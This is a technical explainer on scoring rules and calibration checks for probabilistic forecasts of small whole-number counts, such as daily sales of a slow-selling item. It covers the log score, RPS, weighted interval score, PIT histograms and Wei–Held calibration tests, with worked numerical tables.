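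The other half of the dispute is about how severely to penalize errors. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), the economist Reinhard Selten criticized the log score in 1998 because it has no upper limit and reacts strongly to small changes in the forecast. Suppose the shop forecast is right to give 3 or more sales a probability of 0.08. One forecaster says 0.01 and another says 0.15, so both are wrong by 0.07. On average, the quadratic score for this event (the corresponding term of the RPS) penalizes the two errors equally, while the log score penalizes the error of the forecaster who said 0.01 more than four times as heavily. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts of a yes/no event have errors of equal size in opposite directions, the log score ranks the less confident one higher.

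Whether this is a flaw depends on the decision. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper score for a yes/no event as an average over decision-makers with different costs. The quadratic score weights every cost ratio equally, while the log score gives more weight to decision-makers whose choices depend on probabilities close to 0 or 1. Brehmer and colleagues found the same difference between squared error and the Poisson score.

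### Two forecasts in opposite orders

Suppose a third forecaster copies the shop forecast but thinks 4 sales almost never happen. This trimmed forecast lowers the probability of 4 sales from 0.03 to 0.001 and raises the probability of no sales from 0.55 to 0.579.

| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Shop forecast | 1.185 | 0.510 |
| Poisson rival | 1.237 | 0.519 |
| Trimmed forecast | 1.259 | 0.514 |

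The log score ranks the competing Poisson forecast above the trimmed forecast, and the RPS reverses the order. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the rankings are based on long-run average scores.

The RPS gives the better ranking for stocking the shelf. The trimmed forecast has the correct quantiles at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 and is wrong only at 0.99, while the Poisson forecast is correct only at 0.9. The log score gives the better ranking for someone who needs the probability of 4 sales, because the Poisson forecast understates it by a factor of about 5 and the trimmed forecast by a factor of 30. Forecasting deaths or earthquakes is often closer to the second case.

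The log score has this advantage only when the record is long. About 40% of 30-day periods have no day with 4 sales, and in those periods the trimmed forecast almost always gets a better log score than even the shop forecast.

The ranked log score, which few people use, falls between the two. It is sensitive to distance but penalizes tail errors heavily, and two thirds of the gap in score between the shop forecast (1.602) and the Poisson rival (1.652) comes from the events "2 or fewer" and "3 or fewer".

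Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, recommend reporting several scores, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* recommends always including the log score. Scores can disagree, as they did when Held and Meyer forecast weekly cases of influenza-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead over four seasons. Among four sophisticated models, the one with the best Dawid–Sebastiani score (16.13) had the worst log score (9.25). A naive forecast based on the same calendar week in earlier years beat all four on both scores. These counts often run to thousands, so the result is weak evidence about which score suits small counts. Reporting several scores is sensible, but, as with point forecasts, the evaluator should name the main one beforehand.

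### Forecasts made of samples

Many models simulate tomorrow's count many times and give the resulting set of counts as the forecast, instead of a formula for the probabilities. If none of the simulated counts equals the observed one, its estimated probability is 0 and the log score is infinite, which makes the average score over all days infinite too.

Even a perfect forecaster can easily get an infinite log score. Suppose that every evening a forecaster simulates 100 days from the true distribution, the shop forecast. The chance that none of the 100 has 4 sales is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. Across all counts, the chance of at least one infinite log score within a year is 47%.

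The RPS of a set of samples is always finite, but sampling makes the expected score worse. With m samples, the perfect forecaster's expected RPS is 0.5102 × (1 + 1/m), because the simulated frequencies vary around the true probabilities. At m = 10 this is 0.561, worse than the 0.519 of a rival who submits exact Poisson probabilities. The perfect forecaster needs at least 56 samples to beat that rival.

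Held and Meyer mention two remedies for infinite log scores. The better one for counts, if the model allows it, is to average the simulated distributions rather than use the simulated counts. Many models first simulate a rate and then draw a count from a Poisson distribution with that rate. If two simulated rates are 0.3 and 1.5, the Poisson probabilities of 4 sales are 0.0003 and 0.0471. The forecast probability is their average, 0.024, even if neither simulated count was 4. This calculates the forecast more accurately without changing the scoring rule.

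The other remedy is to fit a smooth curve, a density, to the samples and take the log of its height at the outcome. This is risky with whole numbers because the height of a density is not a probability. A forecaster could put the 0.55 for no sales into a spike 0.001 wide. The density there is 550, which gives a log score of −6.3, and halving the width lowers the score by another 0.69. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a prediction contest in 2005. An evaluator can avoid it by scoring the area under the curve that belongs to each whole number instead of the height. The R package described in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) didn't accept whole-number forecasts for its log score at the time, because its implementation needed a density.

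### Smoothing and bins

A blunter way to avoid infinite scores is to mix a little probability for every count into the forecast. If forecasters do this before submitting, the log score stays strictly proper, because they are just reporting a different forecast. If the evaluator does it to everyone's forecasts, forecasters can expect a better score by submitting something other than what they believe.

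If the evaluator replaces each forecast with 90% of itself plus 0.02 on each count from 0 to 4, an honest report of the shop forecast has an expected log score of 1.192. Reporting 0.589, 0.256, 0.111, 0.033 and 0.011 improves the expected score to 1.185, because the evaluator's mixing turns this report back into the shop forecast. The best report is therefore overconfident, and its probability for 4 sales is just over a third of what the forecaster believes. The incentive to misreport shrinks quickly as the mixing is reduced. With 1% mixing, the gain is below 0.0001, too small to matter.

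Crediting forecasts for near misses does much more damage. Gneiting and Raftery show that a weather forecast score based on the probability in a neighbourhood of the outcome is not proper. A similar score for counts is minus the log of the probability within one unit of the outcome. Under this score, an honest report of the shop forecast has an expected loss of 0.40. A report of 0.91 for 1 unit and 0.09 for 3 units has an expected loss of only 0.27, although it gives no probability to a day without sales, which happens 55% of the time.

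An evaluator can group the counts into separate bins, such as 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more", and take the log of the probability of the bin that occurred. (The organisers of a competition on conflict deaths also used bins.) This score is strictly proper for the bin probabilities. It is proper but not strictly proper for the full distribution, because forecasts that differ only in how they divide the last bin score the same. With these four bins, the gap in log score between the Poisson rival and the shop forecast falls from 0.052 to 0.039, but the perfect forecaster with 100 samples has less than a 1% chance of an infinite score in a year instead of 47%. The bins must be fixed in advance and must not overlap, since overlapping bins bring back the neighbourhood problem.

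Gneiting and Raftery warn that dividing a score by a reference forecast's score to get a "skill score" also generally makes it improper. For the quadratic score, they cite a proof that the advantage of misreporting disappears as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem matters mainly in short contests.

### Software

In R, the choice of package depends mostly on the form of the forecast:

- **tscount** calculates all seven scores in the table above for Poisson and negative binomial forecasts.
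- **surveillance**, whose scoring functions are by Meyer and Paul, calculates the log, ranked probability, Dawid–Sebastiani and squared error scores for the same two distributions. It offers the normalized squared error only on request because it is improper.
- **scoringRules** has the log score and the RPS for many distributions.
- **topmodels**, described in topmodels' *Infrastructure for Forecasting and Assessment of Probabilistic Models* (2025), calculates the same two scores for fitted regression models.
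- **scoring**, documented by Merkle (2018), in *Proper Scoring Rules*, covers families that include the quadratic, log and spherical scores, with versions for ordered outcomes.

Scoring conventions differ between programs and papers. For example, *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* uses the log score as its primary measure, defines it as a reward and also reports the loss. A quick way to test any scoring function is to score the Poisson rival on a day with 4 sales. As losses, the log score should be 5.04, the RPS 2.80 and the Dawid–Sebastiani score 13.54.

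## How are several quantiles or an interval scored together?

Many forecasters publish several quantiles, or an interval such as "0 to 2 units with 80% probability", instead of a full distribution. The log score doesn't work for these forecasts because they don't give the probability of the count that occurred. Quantile loss can score each quantile separately, and the usual scores for intervals and lists of quantiles are sums of these losses.

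### The interval score

A central 80% interval runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. Let α be the total probability left outside the interval (here 0.2), l and u its two ends, and y the outcome. Then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

A wide interval gets a larger penalty than a narrow one. A miss adds a penalty of 2/α for each unit of distance between y and the interval, which is 4 per unit for a 50% interval and 10 per unit for an 80% interval. The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval.

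This follows from quantile loss at the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. Suppose first that y lies inside the interval. The lower end is y − l too low and the upper end is u − y too high, and each unit costs α/2, so the two losses add up to (α/2)(u − l). Now suppose y lies above u. The lower end costs (α/2)(y − l) and the upper end costs (1 − α/2)(y − u). Since y − l is the width plus y − u, the sum is

(α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

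An outcome below l works the same way. Multiplying the sum of the two losses by 2/α gives the interval score, so a forecaster who reports the two quantiles honestly gets the best expected score. Some papers, such as *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), use the plain sum, which makes their scores for an 80% interval a tenth as large.

### The weighted interval score

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a score for a median m and K central intervals, the weighted interval score (WIS). With its usual weights it is

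WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

Weighting each interval score by α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in its penalty terms, so each interval contributes the sum of the quantile losses at its two endpoints. Half the absolute error of the median is the quantile loss at level 0.5. The weighted interval score (WIS) is therefore twice the average quantile loss over all 2K + 1 levels, two for each of the K intervals and one for the median. If the forecaster gives only a median, the WIS equals the absolute error.

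For the shop forecast, the median is 0, the central 50% interval is 0 to 1, and the central 80% interval is 0 to 2.

| Units sold | 50% interval score | 80% interval score | Absolute error | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | (0 + 0.25 + 0.2) / 2.5 = 0.18 |
| 4 | 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 | 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 | 4 | (2 + 3.25 + 2.2) / 2.5 = 2.98 |

### Dispersion, under-prediction and over-prediction

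The WIS splits into three parts. Dispersion comes from the widths of the intervals, under-prediction is the penalty for outcomes above the intervals or the median, and over-prediction is the penalty for outcomes below them. The competing Poisson forecast has the same two intervals as the shop forecast, but its median is 1.

| Forecast | Units sold | Dispersion | Under-prediction | Over-prediction | WIS |
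|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Shop | 4 | 0.18 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.98 |
| Shop | Long-run average | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Poisson rival | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Poisson rival | 4 | 0.18 | 2.60 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Poisson rival | Long-run average | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

The averages assume that the shop forecast is right, but nearly two thirds of its score is still under-prediction and none is over-prediction, because its median and the lower ends of both intervals are 0 and sales can't fall below 0. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns that a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal parts, so a large part doesn't prove bias. Unequal parts are normal for slow-selling items.

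A shopkeeper who fears running out would gain nothing by choosing the rival for its lower under-prediction score, because both forecasts give the same 0.9 quantile and the whole difference in that column comes from the median. The under-prediction part is not a proper score by itself. A forecaster can reduce it to zero by submitting 4 at every level, but that forecast has a WIS of 3.24.

Surplus stock is also hard to see in the split. If the shop prepares 2 units and sells none, the over-prediction part is still 0 because the outcome lies inside the interval, and the loss is counted under dispersion. A user who cares about the direction of errors can instead split each quantile loss by whether the outcome was above or below the quantile. For the shop forecast, this gives an average loss of 0.39 for shortage and 0.11 for surplus.

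The split is more useful for explaining why one model beat another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models' one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in the 2016/17 season. The intervals were about equally wide, but one model had much larger penalties for misses, and its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for the other. Papers can differ in which misses they call over-prediction and under-prediction. *EpiFlow* (2026), which calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, gives a formula that labels an outcome below the interval as under-prediction, even though the forecast was too high.

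### Averaging over every level

As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the WIS approaches the ranked probability score (RPS). To see why, we can fix the outcome y and consider one step of the staircase, from k to k + 1.

If k is below y, the quantile at level τ under-predicts across this step whenever it is k or less, which means whenever τ ≤ F(k). The step then adds τ to the quantile loss. Averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, it adds

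∫ τ dτ from 0 to F(k) = F(k)² / 2

If k is y or more, the quantile over-predicts across the step from k to k + 1 whenever τ > F(k). The step then adds 1 − τ to the loss, which contributes (1 − F(k))² / 2 when averaged over all levels. Summed over all steps, the average loss is half the sum of squared gaps between the forecast and observed cumulative probabilities, which is half the RPS. For the shop forecast, the expected quantile loss averaged over all levels is 0.255, and the expected RPS is 0.510.

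In practice, lists of quantile levels are short and often unevenly spaced. The table gives expected scores if the shop forecast is right, for the five levels used above and for the two lists that the American COVID-19 forecast hub used. The trimmed forecast from the previous section cuts the probability of 4 sales from 0.03 to 0.001.

| Levels | Shop forecast | Poisson rival | Trimmed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
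| 5 (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9) | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| 7 (the same plus 0.025 and 0.975) | 0.386 | 0.401 | 0.387 |
| 23 (0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.10 … 0.95, 0.975, 0.99) | 0.455 | 0.464 | 0.457 |
| All levels (RPS) | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The trimmed forecast and the right one get the same score on the five levels. Moving the top 8% of the probability from 3 and 4 sales to 100 sales wouldn't change the score either, because the 0.9 quantile would still be 2. Someone who later needs the missing levels can't safely guess them. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, call it unreliable to estimate the 1st or 99th percentile from quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9.

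The same forecast scores 0.500, 0.386 or 0.455 depending on the list of levels, so WIS values computed from different levels aren't comparable. The longer lists score lower because their extra levels lie at the ends, where quantile loss is small, and the WIS weights every level equally. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) recommends weighting each level by the range of probability it represents. Weighting each of the 23 levels by the range between the midpoints to its neighbours gives the shop forecast a score of 0.510, which equals the RPS to three decimals.

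For slow items, the low levels barely distinguish one forecaster from another, but they still make up much of the score. The shop forecast's quantile is 0 at the lowest 13 of the 23 levels, and these 13 contribute nearly half of its expected score.

### The COVID-19 forecast hubs

The WIS became widely known through the COVID-19 forecast hubs, which collected forecasts from many teams in a common format. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched the US hub in April 2020. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, report that by May 2022 the hub held over 92 million point and quantile predictions from 110 models. Teams could submit 23 quantiles for deaths and hospital admissions but only seven for cases, to limit the volume of data, because the hub accepted case forecasts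 for more than 3,000 counties.

Earlier forecasting contests on influenza and dengue asked for the probability of each of a set of bins and used the log score. Bracher and colleagues explain that this did not suit a new epidemic because the range of plausible counts differed enormously between places and changed from week to week, so nobody could define sensible bins in advance. Quantiles avoid this problem because they don't need bins. For small counts, the bins can simply be 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a hub for slow-selling items or rare deaths could just as well collect the probability of each count.

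Approximating the log score from the quantiles would not have worked either, because the score of an outcome outside the 98% interval would depend on what the evaluator assumed about the tail. With more than 50 states and territories, about one outcome a week would fall outside that interval even if every forecast were perfectly calibrated.

Using the WIS instead of the log score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and a wide spread and one with mean 80 and a narrower spread. If the outcome is 190, the first does better on the log score (9.37 against 9.69), but the second does better on the WIS (88.9 against 105.3; figures from Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*). They defend the WIS in this case because a hospital preparing for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast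 and 118 under the first. They add that the log score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The WIS is in units of the outcome, so places with many cases dominate an average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of both forecasts and outcomes before scoring. Epidemics grow multiplicatively, and on a logarithmic scale an error of 10% counts about the same whether the number is 1,000 or 100,000. The score stays proper because it is quantile loss with g(x) = log x (see the newsvendor section), and the same quantile is best for any increasing g. Taking the logarithm of the score itself, however, makes it improper and rewards overconfidence.

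Bosse and colleagues tested this on seven models that had forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths for 32 locations in the European hub between March 2021 and December 2022. The models mostly kept their order on single forecasts, but their rankings changed noticeably when scores were averaged over many places and dates. The hub's combined forecast stayed first on both scales. One model rose for cases because its overshoots were now penalized less, and the hub's simple baseline fell because it often put substantial probability on zero.

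Small counts can be zero, which has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number before taking logs. On this scale, the shop item's 80% interval, 0 to 2, is 56 times as wide as an interval from 100 to 102.

This can also reverse a ranking of forecasts for slow items. Suppose another forecaster has the right probability for no sales but twice the true probability for 3 or more, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.19, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.08 for the counts from 0 to 4.

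| Forecast | Expected RPS | Expected RPS of log(sales + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop forecast | 0.510 | 0.264 |
| Poisson rival | 0.519 | 0.270 |
| Doubled tail | 0.523 | 0.268 |

The rival ranks second on the ordinary scale but lower on the logarithmic scale, where its error about zero sales counts for more.

The result also depends on the number added. If it is 0.001, the step from 0 to 1 is ten times as long as the step from 1 to 2, and the score measures little except whether anything sold. If it is 10, which Bosse and colleagues suggest for forecasts that include zero, the first four steps are nearly equal, and the score for the shop item is almost the ordinary RPS in other units. By their rule of thumb, the number added makes little difference only when counts are more than five times as large. Counts from 0 to 4 are too small for that, so the score no longer measures relative error, which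 is its main attraction.

The square root is a suggested alternative for Poisson counts because it makes the variance roughly constant when the mean is large. The variance of the square root is then about 0.25, but it is 0.37 at a mean of 0.76 and 0.05 at a mean of 0.05. For a collection of slow-selling items, the ordinary scale seems the better default, with a logarithmic score as a supplement if some items sell in the hundreds.

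### When shortage is the main fear

The WIS weights the 0.1 quantile as heavily as the 0.9 quantile. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) points out that the equal weights were chosen to approximate the RPS and its continuous version, not to match any public health decision. The paper also describes the WIS as an average over planners with different cost ratios, so equal weights count planners who are more concerned about surplus as much as those who are more concerned about shortage.

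That is a poor match for a shop that loses far more from a missed sale than from an unsold unit. Most of the RPS gap between the Poisson forecast and the shop forecast comes from their different probabilities of no sales, which affect only quantile levels around the median. A shop with a cost ratio of 9 to 1 does not use those levels.

The remedy is to put more weight on the upper levels. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) illustrates a version that counts only levels above 0.75, which for a stock decision means cost ratios above 3 to 1. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) lists a gentler one, which weights each level by its square. For the shop example, counting only levels above 0.75 changes the comparison considerably:

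| Forecast | Loss above the shop forecast, all levels | Loss above the shop forecast, levels over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson rival | 0.0093 | 0.0025 |
| Trimmed forecast | 0.0034 | 0.0025 |
| Doubled tail | 0.0125 | 0.0114 |

The trimmed forecast's clear lead over the rival disappears. The score still heavily penalizes the forecaster who doubled the tail for setting quantiles too high.

Weighting the days instead of the levels would remove this protection. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose an evaluator averages the RPS only over days with 3 or more sales, since those are the days when shops run out. The honest shop forecast then averages 2.14. A forecaster who says every day that 3 units will sell with probability 0.625 and 4 with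 probability 0.375 gets a better score, 0.23, but following that forecast would overstock a product that usually doesn't sell at all.

Upper levels also need a longer record. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) finds that scores at levels such as 0.95 and 0.99 are extremely skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. When only the levels above 0.75 are scored, the shop forecast's lead over the Poisson rival takes about 1,000 days to reach two standard errors, compared with 245 under the ordinary RPS.

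## How can calibration be checked when outcomes are small whole numbers?

Scores rank forecasters against each other, but an RPS of 0.519 doesn't show whether the Poisson rival's probabilities match what happens in the shop. With small counts, a simple first check is to add up the probabilities the forecaster gave to each count over a year and compare each total with the number of days on which that count occurred.

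| Units sold | Days in a year, if the shop forecast is right | Days the Poisson rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 171 |
| 1 | 91 | 130 |
| 2 | 44 | 49 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 or more | 11 | 3 |

Marginal calibration means that the forecast frequency of each count agrees with its observed frequency. *Fall Risk Assessment Tools for Elderly Living in the Community* includes a table comparing the two for the number of falls that people reported.

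The table ignores which forecast belonged to which day. Suppose that the shop item really does sell better at weekends, with these probabilities, which average out to the shop forecast over a week:

| Units sold | Monday to Friday | Saturday and Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A forecaster who issues the weekend forecast on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the weekday forecast at weekends, still matches the yearly totals exactly. Catching this error requires comparing each day's outcome with that day's forecast.

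### The probability integral transform

The usual calibration check is the probability integral transform (PIT). Each day's PIT value is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome or anything lower. If the outcome is continuous, such as temperature, and the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile, another tenth fall between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat.

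When outcomes are counts, even a perfect forecaster's PIT values are not uniform. Under the shop forecast, the PIT value can only be 0.55, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 or 1. In a histogram with ten bins, a perfect forecaster gets 55% of days in the bin that ends at 0.6, 25% in the bin that ends at 0.8, 20% in the last bin and none in the others. The gaps appear because the forecast's cumulative distribution function rises in jumps.

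### Repair by random numbers

The randomized PIT replaces each value with a random point on the riser that the outcome belongs to:

u = F(y − 1) + v × (F(y) − F(y − 1))

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1, and F(−1) is 0. A day with no sales gets a random value between 0 and 0.55, a day with one sale gets a random value between 0.55 and 0.80, and so on. If the shop forecast is right, 55% of the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.55, 25% are spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.80, and the rest follow the same pattern, so the histogram is flat again. This holds for each day separately, so the method still works when the forecast changes daily.

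Both *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* and *pit_histogram_sample*, the manual page of an R function for these histograms, print the formula with F(y) in place of the first F(y − 1). That version gives values above 1.

Because the values are drawn at random, two evaluators with the same forecasts and outcomes get different histograms. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) draws 30 random values for each outcome, or 840 for a 28-day forecast. This makes the histogram more stable, but there are still only 28 outcomes, so a test that treated the 840 values as independent would report miscalibration far too often.

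### Repair without random numbers

Czado and colleagues proposed a version that needs no random draws. Instead of placing a day at one random point of its stretch, it spreads the day evenly over the whole stretch:

1. For each day, find the stretch from F(y − 1) to F(y).
2. Work out what fraction of that stretch lies in each bin.
3. Average these fractions over all days to get the height of each bar.

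On a day with one sale, the stretch under the Poisson rival runs from 0.468 to 0.823. About 9% of it lies in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, 28% in each of the next three bins, and 6.5% in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The table shows the long-run heights of all ten bars if the shop forecast is right.

| Bins | Shop forecast | Poisson rival |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four from 0 to 0.4 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | 10.2% |
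| Each of the three from 0.5 to 0.8 | 10% | 7.0% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 13.2% |

The rival forecast's histogram is U-shaped, which usually indicates too little spread. In the study of falls, which used real data, Poisson forecasts also gave a U-shaped histogram, while negative binomial forecasts gave a flat one. An upside-down U means too much spread. Bracher and colleagues saw this shape in both influenza models they compared, one of which had hardly any outcomes in its two extreme bins.

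Spreading the days makes the bars much steadier. After 100 days, the shop forecast's first bar typically differs from 10% by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the randomized version. The rival's first bar is only 1.8 points too high, so the noise in the randomized version could easily hide the error.

Bias tilts the histogram. If a forecaster uses a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5 for the shop item, zero sales has a forecast probability of only 0.22, and 55% of the days fall in the first 22% of the scale. A tall left side means that the forecasts are too high. Bracher and colleagues reverse the labels for the two directions, which doesn't fit their own formula. The muddled forecaster also gets a tall left side, with 27% of days in the first bin instead of 10%.

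For slow-selling items, much of the histogram is uninformative. The rival's first four bars are equal because each day without a sale contributes equally to all four. If a forecast gives zero sales a probability of 0.95, the first nine bars are identical, and together they show only whether that probability was about right. Narrower bins help at the upper end. With 20 bins, the rival's last bar is 8.7% where it should be 5%.

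Yang (2024) instead used the double PIT, which keeps the plain values F(y) and compares them with the distribution they should have if the forecasts are right. For the shop forecast, F(y) should be 0.55 on 55% of days, 0.80 on 25%, and so on. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, prove that passing either check does not guarantee passing the other. One of their examples, with six different forecasts over three outcomes, passes the randomized PIT check but fails the double PIT check. The two checks are equivalent only when the outcome has two possible values, as for an item that never sells more than one unit.

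### Checking a quantile

Many forecasters publish only quantiles, and a natural check is to count how often the outcome is at or below the forecast. For a 0.9 quantile, this share should be 90% if the outcome is continuous. For the shop item, no whole number gives exactly 90%. The 0.9 quantile is 2, and even with a perfect forecast, sales are 2 or fewer on 92% of days.

The right condition for a quantile q at level τ, which Resin and colleagues call unconditional quantile calibration, has two halves:

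share of outcomes below q ≤ τ ≤ share of outcomes at or below q

The quantile is too high if the left half of the condition fails and too low if the right half fails. The table applies the condition to both forecasts, assuming that the shop forecast is right.

| Level | Shop quantile | Below, at or below | Rival's quantile | Below, at or below | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0%, 55% | 1 | 55%, 80% | Too high |
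| 0.9 | 2 | 80%, 92% | 2 | 80%, 92% | None |
| 0.95 | 3 | 92%, 97% | 2 | 80%, 92% | Too low |
| 0.99 | 4 | 97%, 100% | 3 | 92%, 97% | Too low |

An evaluator who expects exactly 90% coverage might think 92% is too cautious and tell the shop to prepare one unit fewer. The shop would then cover demand on only 80% of days, and at a cost ratio of 9 to 1, its average cost would rise by 43%.

Intervals have the same problem at both ends. The shop forecast's central 50% interval, 0 to 1, contains 80% of outcomes, and its 80% interval, 0 to 2, contains 92%. Reporting interval coverage for slow-selling items will nearly always make good forecasts look too wide.

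If the forecaster publishes the whole distribution, a sharper check is to compare the observed frequency with the forecast probability instead of with 0.9. The shop forecast gives 2 or fewer sales a probability of 0.92, and the rival gives 0.958. The observed frequency was 92%, which matches the shop forecast and shows that the rival is miscalibrated even where its quantile is correct.

### Quantile reliability diagrams

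Quantile forecasts can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated on the days when they take a particular value. For example, a forecaster who overreacts to a weekend rise in counts might give a 0.9 quantile of 1 on weekdays, which is too low, and 4 at weekends, which is too high. These errors can offset each other in the overall coverage.

| Days | Forecast | Share below | Share at or below | 0.9 quantile of actual sales |
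|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | 1 | 75% | 93% | 1 |
| Saturday and Sunday | 4 | 92% | 100% | 3 |
| All days | | 80% | 95% | |

Over all days the condition holds, since 80% ≤ 90% ≤ 95%. At weekends it fails, because 92% of outcomes lie below the forecast.

To draw a quantile reliability diagram, the evaluator groups the days by quantile forecast, finds the actual quantile of the outcomes in each group, and plots it against the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the points are (1, 1) and (4, 3), so the second lies below the diagonal.

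Small counts make the diagram easy to draw, because the forecasts take only a few values and so group easily. They also make it coarse, so a group whose true quantile is 3 can lie exactly on the diagonal even when the forecast probability of 4 or more is badly wrong. Each quantile level needs its own diagram, and the highest forecasts often occur on only a few days.

### Wei and Held's tests

Readers have to judge a histogram by eye. Wei and Held (2014) devised two families of formal calibration tests for counts. The first tests whether the chance of exceeding the forecast is the same for high and low forecasts. The second compares a forecaster's log score, RPS or Dawid–Sebastiani score with the score expected if the forecasts were correct, rather than with a rival's score.

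Any predictive distribution implies an average score and a variance for that score. Meyer (2015), in *Calibration tests for count data based on proper scoring rules*, gives the code for two test statistics. The basic one is

z = Σ (score − expected score) / √(Σ variance of the score)

If the forecasts are calibrated, z is close to a standard normal variable, so values beyond about ±2 suggest a problem. The alternative statistic divides each day's gap by its own standard deviation, adds up the results, and divides the sum by √n. The two statistics are identical when the forecast is the same every day. *Calibration Tests for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, from the surveillance package, uses the alternative by default because it is recommended for low counts.

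The choice of score matters a good deal. If the shop forecast is right, the Poisson rival expects an average log score of 1.150 and gets 1.237. The number of days before the expected z reaches 2 is:

| Score | Rival expects | Rival gets | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 0.726 | 1.150 | 74 |
| RPS | 0.444 | 0.519 | 113 |
| Log | 1.150 | 1.237 | 257 |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score performs best here because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance, and the rival's fault is its variance. For the same reason, no amount of data would help this version of the test reject the forecast for the item that customers buy singly or in threes, because that item's sales have the same mean and variance as the forecast.

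In simulations, Wei and Held found that their tests kept false alarms close to the intended rate and had sufficient power to detect miscalibration. They also detected miscalibrated forecasts of weekly meningococcal disease cases in Germany from 2001 to 2006. That series differs somewhat from the shop's sales. A model of it in a package guide on CRAN, the archive of R packages, uses 311 weeks of counts that range up to about 30. With the fitted overdispersion, the variance at 10 cases a week is about 40% larger than the mean, much the same ratio as for the shop item, but counts of around ten a week give more information about spread than ten days with mostly no sales.

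With only a few counts, a calibration test can fail to detect wrong forecasts. An example on the manual page for the tests generates six counts from negative binomial distributions with means from 0.1 to 100. The test does not reject the correct forecasts (p = 0.99), and it rejects forecasts with far too little spread (p = 0.00004). But it also does not reject forecasts that set every mean to 1, with p = 0.70 under the Dawid–Sebastiani score and 0.13 under the RPS.

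### Kolassa's retail sales

Kolassa used the randomized PIT to reach the conclusions about retail sales described earlier, and combined a retailer's 1,000 series in two ways. The first pools all the PIT values and tests whether they are uniform. The second tests each series separately and plots the 1,000 test statistics to show whether a method fails on all items or only some.

By both summaries, the Poisson regression did clearly worse than the weekday history and the negative binomial regression. Kolassa also found that every method gave too little probability to high sales. The pooled values matter because a single series of 100 days could seldom reveal this, as the next calculation shows. Kolassa adds that it is hard to check whether a model gets the dependence between days right when counts are low, because the tests have little power.

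### How long a record does it take?

The earlier sections measured evidence by the number of days after which an expected gap reaches two standard errors. At that point a test at the usual 5% threshold finds the error about half of the time, and a test that should find it 80% of the time needs roughly twice as many days. The same yardstick applies to the Poisson rival's probabilities:

| Event | Rival's probability | True probability | Days needed |
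|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0.468 | 0.55 | 150 |
| 3 or more | 0.042 | 0.08 | 200 |
| 4 or more | 0.008 | 0.03 | 230 |

A year of data is probably enough for a shop to tell that the rival forecast's tail is too thin, but three months is not. The error at zero shows up sooner than the error in the tail, but a stocking decision at 9 to 1 or above depends on the tail.

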